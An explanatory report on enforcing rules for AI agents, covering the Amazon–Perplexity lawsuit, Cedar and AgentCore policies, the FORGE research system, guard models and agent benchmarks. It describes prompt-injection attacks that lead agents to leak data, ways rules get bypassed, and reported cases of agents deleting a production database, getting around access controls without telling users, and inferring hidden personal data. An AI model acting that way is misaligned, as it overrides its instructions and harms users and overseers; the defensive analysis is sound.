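Part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about how the Assistant identifies itself. A browser sends a short text with each request, the user-agent string, that tells the website which browser it is. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Because the sender chooses this text, a website that relies on it needs the cooperation of the company it wants to block. Google Cloud's gateway can require a certificate because the organisation using it controls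 both the agents and the gateway, whereas Amazon doesn't control its customers' browsers.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News Service reported. Stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

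The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's systems and compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in addresses automatically. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon answered that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed them.

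On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon with the help of the Assistant, which is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. But they ruled only on the two hacking laws and only on these facts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could change if an AI company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

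The ruling is a limited victory for users because the judges added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asked what this means for Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He saw no easy answer. Websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but if every site can forbid agents in its terms, people could face legal trouble for using them to run ordinary errands.

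Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18, FindLaw reported, and the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 20, Amazon then began to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta, with a pop-up message stating that access by an unauthorised agent breaks its Conditions of Use, which are its contract with customers. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused it of misleading the appeals court.

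Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, she had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether Amazon's terms of service can keep out an agent that a customer has invited.

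## How a request is matched and decided

To protect Dana without taking away the salesman's email, a company needs a rule that depends on the recipient. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells AgentCore Policy, which supports such rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it against the customer's rules before the tool runs. The rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for this purpose.

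### The parts of a Cedar rule

In Cedar, a ban on emailing Dana could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"staff-gateway"
)
when { context.input.to.contains("u-4821") }
unless {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "case-officer"
};
```

| Part | In this rule | Meaning |
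|---|---|---|
| Effect | `forbid` | The rule prohibits something; the alternative is `permit` |
| Requester | `principal` | Any signed-in user |
| Action | `action` | The tool that sends email |
| Resource | `resource` | The gateway that the call passes through (its real name would be much longer) |
| Condition | `when` and `unless` | Dana's ID is among the recipients, and the requester is not a case officer |

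The rule assumes that the email tool accepts account IDs. If it accepts only addresses, the administrator has to list Dana's addresses instead.

A small slip in a condition can change the decision. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a user named John should be allowed to issue refunds of $500 or less, but the condition reads `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

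### Why Dana appears as an argument

Dana doesn't appear in the `resource` line of the rule, although the rule protects her. Cedar itself doesn't require her to be left out. In an example from Cedar's documentation, the resource is a photo with an owner and some tags, and a rule forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". A company that built its own system on Cedar could treat Dana's personnel record the same way.

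AgentCore is more restrictive. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it generates the vocabulary for rules from the list of available tools. Each tool becomes an action, the resource is always the gateway, and customers can't define other resource types. The tool's arguments are in `context.input`, so a rule about Dana has to check that field.

This makes it easy to leave gaps. Each tool has its own arguments, so the company needs a separate rule for each one. The calendar tool may put the person in a field called `attendee`, while the personnel tool may use a record number. If the administrator forgets one of these rules, the assistant can still use that tool to act on the person.

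A rule also can't test facts about the target that the call doesn't contain, such as Dana's department. The administrator could list the ID of everyone in the department, but AWS limits each rule to 10 KB, enough for roughly a thousand IDs like Dana's. Cedar has no regular expressions, only a `*` wildcard, so it is poorly suited to matching all the ways someone might write her name.

The information about the requester is harder to tamper with than the arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a user's attributes come from a login token that the model can't manipulate, whereas the model writes the arguments. A prompt injection therefore can't turn the salesman into a case officer. It can change the recipient, but the gateway checks the same value that the email tool will use, so the rule still applies to the actual recipient.

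AgentCore also hides any tool that the rules would block in every case, so the model never tries to use it. The ban on emailing Dana doesn't hide `send_email`, because the decision depends on an argument the model hasn't written yet.

### Prohibitions override permissions

The salesman has a general permission to send email, and the ban on contacting Dana matches the same call. Cedar settles such conflicts with a fixed procedure:

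1. If any prohibition matches, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permission matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, apply the default decision, which in Cedar is always to deny.

This principle is called deny-overrides. The order of the rules doesn't matter, so an administrator can add the ban on contacting Dana without studying the company's other rules, and a colleague can't undo it by adding a permission later.

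However, an exception to a prohibition has to be written into the prohibition itself. If the ban on emailing Dana had no `unless` clause, a separate permission for case officers would have no effect. A broad prohibition can also cancel a narrower permission by accident. In one of AWS's examples, a permission covers refunds under $100 for customers in the "Gold" tier, and a prohibition covers refunds under $500 for the "Gold" and "Platinum" tiers. The permission looks valid but never results in a refund, because the prohibition covers every refund it would allow.

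If a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, even if the rule is a prohibition. Suppose the email tool has an optional `cc` field, and the administrator forbids calls in which `cc` or `to` contains Dana's ID. When the salesman leaves `cc` empty, Cedar tries to read the missing field and produces an error before it checks `to`. It then skips the whole prohibition, and the email can go to Dana. The administrator can prevent this by first checking that the field is present, with `context.input has cc`. When someone writes a rule, AgentCore also checks it against its list of tools and arguments, which catches many such mistakes.

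Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones might make it suddenly refuse everything. Cedar does report the errors, so an application can choose to be stricter. Redpanda's software, which also uses Cedar policies, denies the request if a prohibition fails with an error. This is safer for a rule that protects a person, because people will complain if they can't send their email but may not notice that a prohibition has stopped working.

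### The decision in Datalog

FORGE is a research system that applies the same procedure but can use more information. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, wrote its rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
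```

This means that FORGE must block action *a* if it calls a protected service and has no approval. Before an action runs, FORGE collects a set of facts, *D*ₐ, about the action, the requester's verified identity and roles, and the earlier events that may have influenced it. It then applies the policy *P* to derive everything that follows from those facts:

*E* = Eval(*P*, *D*ₐ)

The decision depends on what *E* contains:

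- If Deny(*a*) ∈ *E*, FORGE blocks the action.
- If Deny(*a*) ∉ *E* and Allow(*a*) ∈ *E*, FORGE allows it.
- If *E* contains neither, FORGE applies the default decision, which the organisation chooses.

If the default is to deny, these are Cedar's three steps. If the default is to allow, the organisation has to write only prohibitions, but any action it forgets to prohibit is allowed. When FORGE blocks an action, it also sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can correct the problem and try again.

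Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which is useful for following chains of any length. Mailing lists are an example, because a list can contain other lists. The ban on emailing Dana could use three rules:

```
Reaches(a, x) :- Recipient(a, x).
Reaches(a, x) :- Reaches(a, y), Member(x, y).
Deny(a) :- Reaches(a, "u-4821"), not HasRole("case-officer").
```

Under these rules, an email reaches everyone in its recipient field and every member of any list it reaches. FORGE blocks the email if it reaches Dana and the requester isn't a case officer. Datalog is guaranteed to finish and give a single answer, even if two lists contain each other.

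Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If the company's copy of a mailing list is out of date and omits Dana, FORGE will conclude that the email doesn't reach her. If the data about roles is missing, FORGE will wrongly block a case officer.

### Rules that run from top to bottom

CrowdStrike's AIDR product evaluates access rules in the order they appear on the administrator's screen. Each rule has one action for when its condition matches and another for when it doesn't. Some actions, such as "Report and Continue", lead to the next rule. Others, such as "Block and Stop" and "Allow and Stop", end the process. If no access rule matches, AIDR moves on to its content detectors rather than automatically refusing the request.

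This system makes exceptions easy to write. An administrator can put "allow case officers" above "block messages about Dana", and neither rule has to mention the other. But a rule near the top can also disable many below it. One of CrowdStrike's examples checks requests from a particular chatbot for US Social Security numbers. For requests from any other application, its action is "Ignore and Stop", which allows the request without logging it. If an administrator copied this example and added a rule about Dana below it, the new rule would apply only to that chatbot.

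AIDR's conditions can compare values exactly, search for part of a word, match a pattern or test for group membership. The basic attributes describe only the user, the application and the model, so a rule about a third person has to rely on something detected in the text.

CrowdStrike gives an example with three rules. The first reports contractors who use the personnel department's chatbot, and the second reports any response that contains an email address, phone number or person's name. Neither blocks anything, because contractors may have good reason to use the chatbot and some personal data may be acceptable. The third blocks the response if both of the others match. This protects anyone who appears in the response, but it treats Dana like everyone else. To write a rule for her alone, an administrator would need a pattern for her name, which could miss her nicknames and match other people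 with the same name.

### Five requests involving Dana Reyes

Suppose the company uses AgentCore with two rules. One permits salespeople to send email through the assistant, and the other is the ban on emailing u-4821, with its exception for case officers.

The salesman asks the assistant to send Dana his draft, and the model produces a `send_email` call with `u-4821` in the `to` field. The permission and the prohibition both match, so the gateway denies the call. If he asks the assistant to send the draft to anyone else, only the permission matches, and the email goes out.

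Now suppose the company uses a top-to-bottom system like CrowdStrike's. The first rule is "if the user is in sales, Allow and Stop", and the second blocks requests that mention Dana. When the salesman makes the same request, he matches the first rule, the process stops, and the assistant emails Dana. Swapping the two rules would fix this. An auditor who read only the rule about Dana would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is the order of the rules.

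In AgentCore, he asks the assistant to send the draft to the `thursday-review` mailing list. The prohibition doesn't match because the list's name differs from `u-4821`, so Dana gets the email along with everyone else. An AgentCore rule can't look up the list's members, so other software would have to expand the list first. The Datalog rules for FORGE would catch this email if the membership data is correct, but they would block the whole message, so nobody at the review would get the draft.

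A personnel case officer then asks the assistant to email Dana about her complaint. The `unless` clause applies, so the prohibition doesn't match. But the company's only permission covers salespeople, and the officer isn't one. No rule matches, so the gateway denies the call by default. AWS's documentation warns that `unless` on a prohibition doesn't grant permission. To allow the email, the company has to add a rule that permits case officers to send email.

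Finally, the salesman asks the assistant to draft a hostile post about Dana. The model can write the post in its reply without using a tool, so the gateway receives no call to match and never applies the default. FORGE has the same gap. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, some attacks succeeded by getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. If the salesman asks the assistant to publish the post, the assistant will make a tool call, but the call's target will be a website, and Dana will appear only in the text.

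CrowdStrike's product does better here because it can inspect both the request and the reply. But a pattern for Dana's name would block a draft of her birthday card as well as a hostile text, because it matches only the name.

A rule can leave such judgements to another model. AgentCore's rules can use the results of content checks on a tool's inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Palumbo and colleagues tried a similar approach with OpenClaw, using separate agents for a man called Alex and his manager. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, Alex's agent drafted a reply that mentioned his doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. One of FORGE's rules used a language model to check whether the reply gave reasons for Alex's absence, and FORGE blocked it.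 The second draft gave only the times when he was busy or free. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the model can make mistakes, and that each disclosure it misses is a breach of privacy.

### Approvals, limits and session history

A company might let the salesman email Dana once a case officer has approved it. AgentCore supports such rules through Dogwood, a separate language whose conditions can refer to earlier events in the same session. Dogwood also accepts Cedar rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval tool has approved the sale within the past hour. The stock and number of shares must match those in the approval, so that approval to sell ten shares doesn't also cover a sale of ten thousand.

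For Dana, the approval would have to be an exception within the ban, since a permission can't override it. The rule would also have to check that the recipient matches the one approved, so that the salesman couldn't use the approval to email someone else. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make an approval valid only once. It also warns that Dogwood's counting function counts events rather than people, so a rule requiring two approvals can't ensure that they came from different people.

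Rules can also limit totals. In one example, an agent may not transfer $3,000 or more within five minutes. It can make two transfers of $1,000, but the gateway denies a third because it counts the transfer under review, which would bring the total to $3,000. A company could also limit how many emails the assistant sends to one person in a day.

Such a limit would stop an assistant stuck in a loop, but not a colleague determined to pester somebody, because the calling software chooses the session ID and a new ID resets the count. AWS says the limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Each condition can look back at most 24 hours, and adding or changing a history rule ends any open sessions.

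An earlier refusal can also affect the decision. AgentCore records denied calls as errors, and a rule can block one tool for a few minutes after AgentCore denies a call to another. For example, if the gateway has just stopped the assistant from looking up Dana's calendar, the company might not want it to search her mailbox next.

Rules about history are easy to get wrong. AgentCore records a request when it authorises the call and a response when the tool succeeds. Suppose a rule forbids a transfer within a minute of another. If the administrator writes `request` instead of `response`, the rule counts each transfer as the one before it, and the gateway blocks all of them. Agents often make several calls at once, and InfoQ (2026) notes that a rule can work when calls come one after another but fail when they overlap. Evaluation may slow down as the log grows, and AWS's tools for mathematically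 checking Cedar rules don't support conditions about history.

### Tracing what influenced an action

An approval given earlier in a session may be unrelated to a later action. FORGE therefore builds an event graph to record which events could have influenced others. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one event to another that may depend on it. To judge an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to the events that may have influenced it.

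Palumbo and colleagues used this to control a programming assistant that could publish code. FORGE blocks publication until every recent edit has passed a security scan. The agent can't satisfy the rule by running the scan first and editing afterwards, because the scan has to depend on the edit. FORGE also keeps a running total of changed lines, and blocks further edits once the agent has changed more than 1,000 without a successful scan.

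The graph can also show whether untrusted text influenced an action. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive file and tries to send an email. FORGE labels an event "tainted" if it contains untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and it traces secrets in the same way. It then applies this rule:

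```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The email goes outside the company and depends on both the vendor's document and the sensitive file, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the document.

The graph shows only that an event *may* have influenced another. FORGE treats each message the model writes as dependent on everything earlier in the conversation, so once an agent has read one untrusted web page, all its later actions are tainted. A policy that blocks every significant action from then on is secure but interferes with ordinary work. Palumbo and colleagues found that an agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under such a policy and 62.5% under one that checks where individual arguments came from.

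The finer policy depends largely on what the user asked for. If a tainted action sends data somewhere, the destination must come from the user's request or another trusted source, such as the organisation's records. The user must also have asked for that type of action, such as a deletion or a cancellation. This policy would stop the assistant from forwarding Dana's schedule to a stranger whose address appeared only in an incoming email.

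It wouldn't stop the salesman from emailing Dana, because he asked for that. Her address may also be in the company's trusted records, in which case the destination test would accept it even if it came from a planted instruction. These rules protect users from having their assistants hijacked, so the company still needs the ban on contacting u-4821.

Users often describe a target without naming it, for example by asking an agent to delete the largest file in a folder. FORGE itself finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent has chosen the same one. At first, the agent could delete that file, read the listing again, and be allowed to delete the second-largest file because it was now the largest. FORGE therefore also blocks a deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

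## Where the rule is checked

AgentCore and FORGE both check tool calls in software outside the model. A company that wants to stop its assistant from contacting Dana could also write the ban into the model's instructions, use a guard model to check for violations, or change the mail server's permissions. The rule could be worded the same way in all four places, but each check would use different information and could stop different things.

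| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The whole conversation, including tool results | Anything the model does, including writing text | The model following the rule |
| A guard model | Whatever text or tool calls the developer sends it | Requests, calls or replies, depending on when it runs | A correct judgement each time |
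| A tool gateway | Each call and its arguments, the requester's identity and sometimes the result | Tool calls, and sometimes data on its way back | Every call passing through it, and correct data about people and groups |
| The target application | The account that signs in and the operation it requests | Any operation in that application, by any route | Permissions narrow enough for the task |

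### The model's instructions

Prompt rules are the easiest to write. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a company's policies between labelled tags in the text the model reads. Its example for an email assistant includes the rule "This read-only app must not modify or send emails". Prompt rules need no second model or extra server, and they can also cover requests that never lead to a tool call, such as the salesman's request for a hostile post about Dana.

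A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the same policy differently, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply it, so their framework also uses ordinary code to restrict tools and files. They leave benchmarks of the prompt-based protections to later work, but *The Agent Knew* (2026) gives an idea of how much models differ. It reports that prompt injections succeeded 7.7% of the time against Gemma-4 and 26% of the time against gpt-oss when both models had been told not to obey instructions inside tool results. Switching models could therefore make a company's rules less effective, even if their wording stays the same.

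Prompt rules may also affect what an assistant says more than what it does. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on mock versions of ServiceNow and the issue tracker Jira. Adding six data-handling rules to the prompt cut the share of final answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%, and the share with a forbidden change to the application fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. With a rule like this, the salesman's assistant might read Dana's calendar and then decline to tell him what it found. The information would still be in the conversation, and he could keep asking for it.

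### Guard models

A guard model can judge things that are hard to define, such as whether a message is threatening, but what it can prevent depends on when it runs. Millstone and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review each message from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, after the agent's tools had run, and replace any message that broke the rules. In 58.6% of trials, protected data had reached the model or the final answer, or the agent had made a forbidden change. The same agent with a tool gateway had no such failures. A guard model that checks actions before they run, like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, could have prevented some of the changes, so the comparison is stronger evidence against late review than against guard models in general.

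Guard models can also block too much. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, which detects prompt injections, on an agent that used DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every attack from a standard set, but the agent completed 54.4% of its ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. New attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Baracaldo describes another attack, FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. It got past all three guard systems its developers tested it against. She also advises against having a model guard itself, since the same attack could fool it in both roles.

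### Tool gateways

A gateway receives a tool call as structured data and applies its rules regardless of any argument the model makes. The gateway that Millstone and colleagues built can also narrow a search before the application runs it, and remove records or fields from the results before the model reads them. This would help with indirect descriptions like "the woman who complained about Mark", because the gateway could drop Dana's complaint from the search results. It could also return the sales team's free slots without Dana's.

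Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials across all configurations, with two Claude models and two GPT-5 models. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Among agents that already had the six prompt rules, adding the gateway reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some tasks asked for things the rules forbade. The share completed without breaking a rule or revealing protected facts rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

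The researchers work at Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of this gateway in production. They also chose tasks in which a rule should usually intervene, so the results don't show how often the gateway would disrupt ordinary work.

The remaining failures show how an agent can learn personal details that have been hidden from it. In four trials, the gateway had removed an email address, but the agent worked it out from the person's name and the usual format of addresses at that domain. In another, the agent searched a hidden email field and reported the number of matches: two for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". These counts revealed part of what the addresses contained, although the agent never received an address.

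A gateway also has to identify which part of a call or result refers to a person. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared their output format. For the others, somebody has to write and maintain a description of the output for the gateway to reliably remove a field.

### The target application's own permissions

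The application that receives a request can check whether the account may perform the operation, whatever route the request took. A rule in the mail server would therefore apply to requests from the email tool, the webmail page and the desktop mail program.

The application can usually identify the account that has signed in, but not the task the assistant is working on. An agent asked to summarise one engineering project may have a login that can read many others. Login systems can issue narrower credentials for a single resource, but Millstone and colleagues point out that this works only if the issuing service has information about the assignment and every application enforces the limits.

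If the assistant signs in as the salesman, the mail server can't distinguish its emails from the ones he types himself. A ban on the server would also stop him from writing to Dana himself, which goes further than the rule in the example. If the assistant has its own account, the server can identify its emails but can't determine whether the salesman or a case officer made the request. To apply the rule correctly, the server would need the identities of both the assistant and the person who made the request.

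### Decision points and enforcement points

A company can keep one copy of the rule for all its tools. Security engineers distinguish a policy enforcement point, which intercepts an action and allows or blocks it, from a policy decision point, which checks the action against the rules and decides whether to allow it. The email tool, the calendar tool and the browser could each have an enforcement point that consults the same decision point. If the company then adds an exception for Dana's manager, it has to change the rule in only one place.

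Baracaldo recommends this design for AI applications. She adds a policy information point, which stores the rules separately from the application. The NIST guide on attribute-based access control uses the same term differently, for the source of facts such as a person's department. She models the enforcement points on Linux, whose developers placed "hooks" at security-relevant points in the core of the operating system. When a program reaches a hook, Linux calls whichever security module the administrator has installed, so an administrator can replace the module without rewriting the rest of the system.

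*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a common format for the requests and decisions that pass between the two kinds of point. A company can therefore buy them from different suppliers, because neither product depends on how the other works internally.

None of this helps if an action can avoid the enforcement points. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's guarantee depends on two conditions:

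- Complete mediation: FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- Faithful observation: the facts that FORGE uses correctly describe the action, the people involved and the events that led to it.

To meet the first condition, FORGE intercepts calls in the software that runs an agent's tools. It also intercepts two common libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code might otherwise contact a website without a further check. It doesn't cover code that opens a network connection another way.

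Hiding a tool from the model isn't enough either, as Millstone and colleagues note, because the tool may still work if something calls it. In Dana's case, if the assistant can also run shell commands, a gateway that checks only `send_email` would miss emails sent that way. The company would have to remove the shell tool or cut off its network access.

In Millstone and colleagues' design, the gateway blocks the call if the check itself fails, meaning that it can't establish the agent's identity, load the rules or finish evaluating them.

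### Strict rules, fuzzy rules and "Pretty Please"

Baracaldo's framework classifies any policy for an AI application in three ways:

- Its definition can be strict, like a list of forbidden words, or fuzzy, like "prevent hateful speech".
- Its enforcement can be hard, meaning that software applies it in the same way every time, or soft, meaning that it relies on a model and may fail.
- It takes effect at a particular place in the system, such as the model itself or the server that provides the tools.

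She mainly recommends using hard enforcement wherever the definition is strict enough to allow it. She calls the alternative "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes the rule into a prompt and hopes that the model complies. Her leading example is a programming agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary database permissions could have prevented this.

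An instruction not to contact Dana could also fail without an attacker. Baracaldo cites a study of how agents react to harmless errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where agents met such an error, they went on to do something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. In over half of these cases, they never told the user.

Some developers use hard enforcement less because it takes more work. Neelou and colleagues argue that many alternatives to prompt rules are impractical because they slow the application down or require developers to restructure it. Baracaldo agrees that prompts are easy to write and accepts them as guidance, but she objects to relying on them for enforcement. Stating the ban in the prompt is still useful, because the model can then tell the salesman at once that it can't contact Dana, without first attempting a call that the gateway will block.

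She also accepts that fuzzy rules need a model's judgement. No program can reliably detect sycophancy by applying a fixed test, so soft enforcement is the best available. By the same reasoning, the company should enforce "do not contact u-4821" in a gateway, but it has to rely on a model for "do not help employees intimidate one another". Some systems combine the two approaches by breaking a vague instruction into smaller steps that software can check one at a time.

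A company with both kinds of rule needs several layers of protection. Baracaldo compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. A model alone is a single slice with a large hole, which refusal training may shrink but no other slice covers.

Her distinction is useful, although a strict definition doesn't guarantee that a rule is correct. For example, she suggests enforcing the strict rule "Remove SSN and names" by matching patterns. Pattern matching works much better for US Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format, than for names. ChatGPT's filter for "David Mayer" was hard enforcement of a strict rule, and it treated every David Mayer alike.

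Layers can also conflict. Baracaldo imagines one policy that stops an agent from sending emails and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user may be at risk of self-harm. Deny-overrides would block the alert, which may be the worse outcome. She describes combining fuzzy and strict policies as an unsolved problem.

### AgentDojo and τ²-bench

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE partly on two widely used benchmarks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first, *AgentDojo*, to measure prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email. In one example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the hidden instruction tells the agent to send a security code to an outside address. Ordinary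 software then usually checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted.

AgentDojo pairs each user task with every attack in the same setting. This gave 629 combinations at first, and later versions have 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Researchers usually report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

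The second benchmark, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tests customer service. It gives an agent tools, a customer database and a written company policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In one airline task that Palumbo and colleagues describe, a customer wants to cancel a booking made by accident. The policy doesn't accept an accidental booking as a reason on its own, and the customer then tries calling it a "change of plans". For airline tasks, the score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

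The answer key is sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what their other flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but was marked wrong because the key required "1628". High scores also may not carry over to new tasks. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), Gemini-3-flash mostly scored between 82% and 94% on a corrected version of the benchmark, but only 28% to 61% on newly generated tasks.

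AgentDojo tests protection from outsiders, and τ²-bench mostly tests what customers may do with their own bookings and orders. Neither benchmark tests a rule like Dana's, which protects a third person from the user.

### FORGE's experiments

FORGE's first experiment compared a prompt rule with a monitor outside the model. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy, and asked it to summarise a document about another company. The document contained a fake compliance audit notice that told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt rule against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all 5 trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all 5 trials under each of three settings, and the agent still completed a legitimate email task every time.

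Under one setting, the agent tried to send nine emails to outsiders. FORGE blocked all nine, but it didn't make the model any harder to fool. The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and a single attack text, so it can't show how often prompt rules fail in general. The small sample matters less for FORGE, because its rules will block such emails every time if the two conditions for its guarantee hold.

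The second experiment used MALADE, a team of five agents that investigates whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. A rule required an agent to obtain approval before it consulted the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests to the database in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 attempts and the agents then obtained approval. They reached the correct conclusion in every trial either way, but FORGE raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, another older model. FORGE's error message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until they got it, so the test shows that they followed the procedure, but not that anyone considered the requests carefully.

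On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with simpler defences. One repeats the user's original request after each batch of tool results, to keep the model on task. Another asks a model at the start which tools the request needs and blocks the rest. Each figure is an average over five runs of the full benchmark:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
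|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeated request | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Repeated request and tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Repeated request and FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE, the policy that checks where individual arguments came from, stopped nearly all of the attacks that got past the repeated request, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Agents recovered and completed the task in only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE blocked something. The tool filter stopped most of the same attacks with about half the drop in completed ordinary tasks, so the better choice depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

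Even the 0.9% overstates how many attacks had any effect, because AgentDojo counts attempts at one of its Slack attacks as successes although FORGE blocked them. Without those cases the rate is 0.2%, and all the remaining successes were hotel recommendations in the agent's final answer, which FORGE doesn't check.

The agent in these tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models can be harder to hijack. In *AutoDojo*, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A company that uses a recent model might therefore gain less from FORGE than the table suggests. These tests also left out attacks that adapt to a defence, which may succeed more often than fixed ones.

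The τ²-bench experiment used the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each attempted the 50 airline tasks four times with FORGE and four times without. All the agents had the airline's written policy in their prompts, and FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of it. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. On 114 retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

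The airline improvement came from tasks in which FORGE intervened. Across the combinations of model and task in which it blocked at least one action, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the others, the average was 84.8% with and without FORGE. Agents also recovered from blocks much more often than on AgentDojo, completing 52 of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked something. This is probably because the blocked action was often a mistake, such as adding a bag the customer hadn't requested, which the agent could correct after reading FORGE's explanation.

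These scores measure completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while breaking the rules. Palumbo and colleagues checked the retail trials run without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks on the benchmark.

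## Who writes the rules and how written policy becomes working rules

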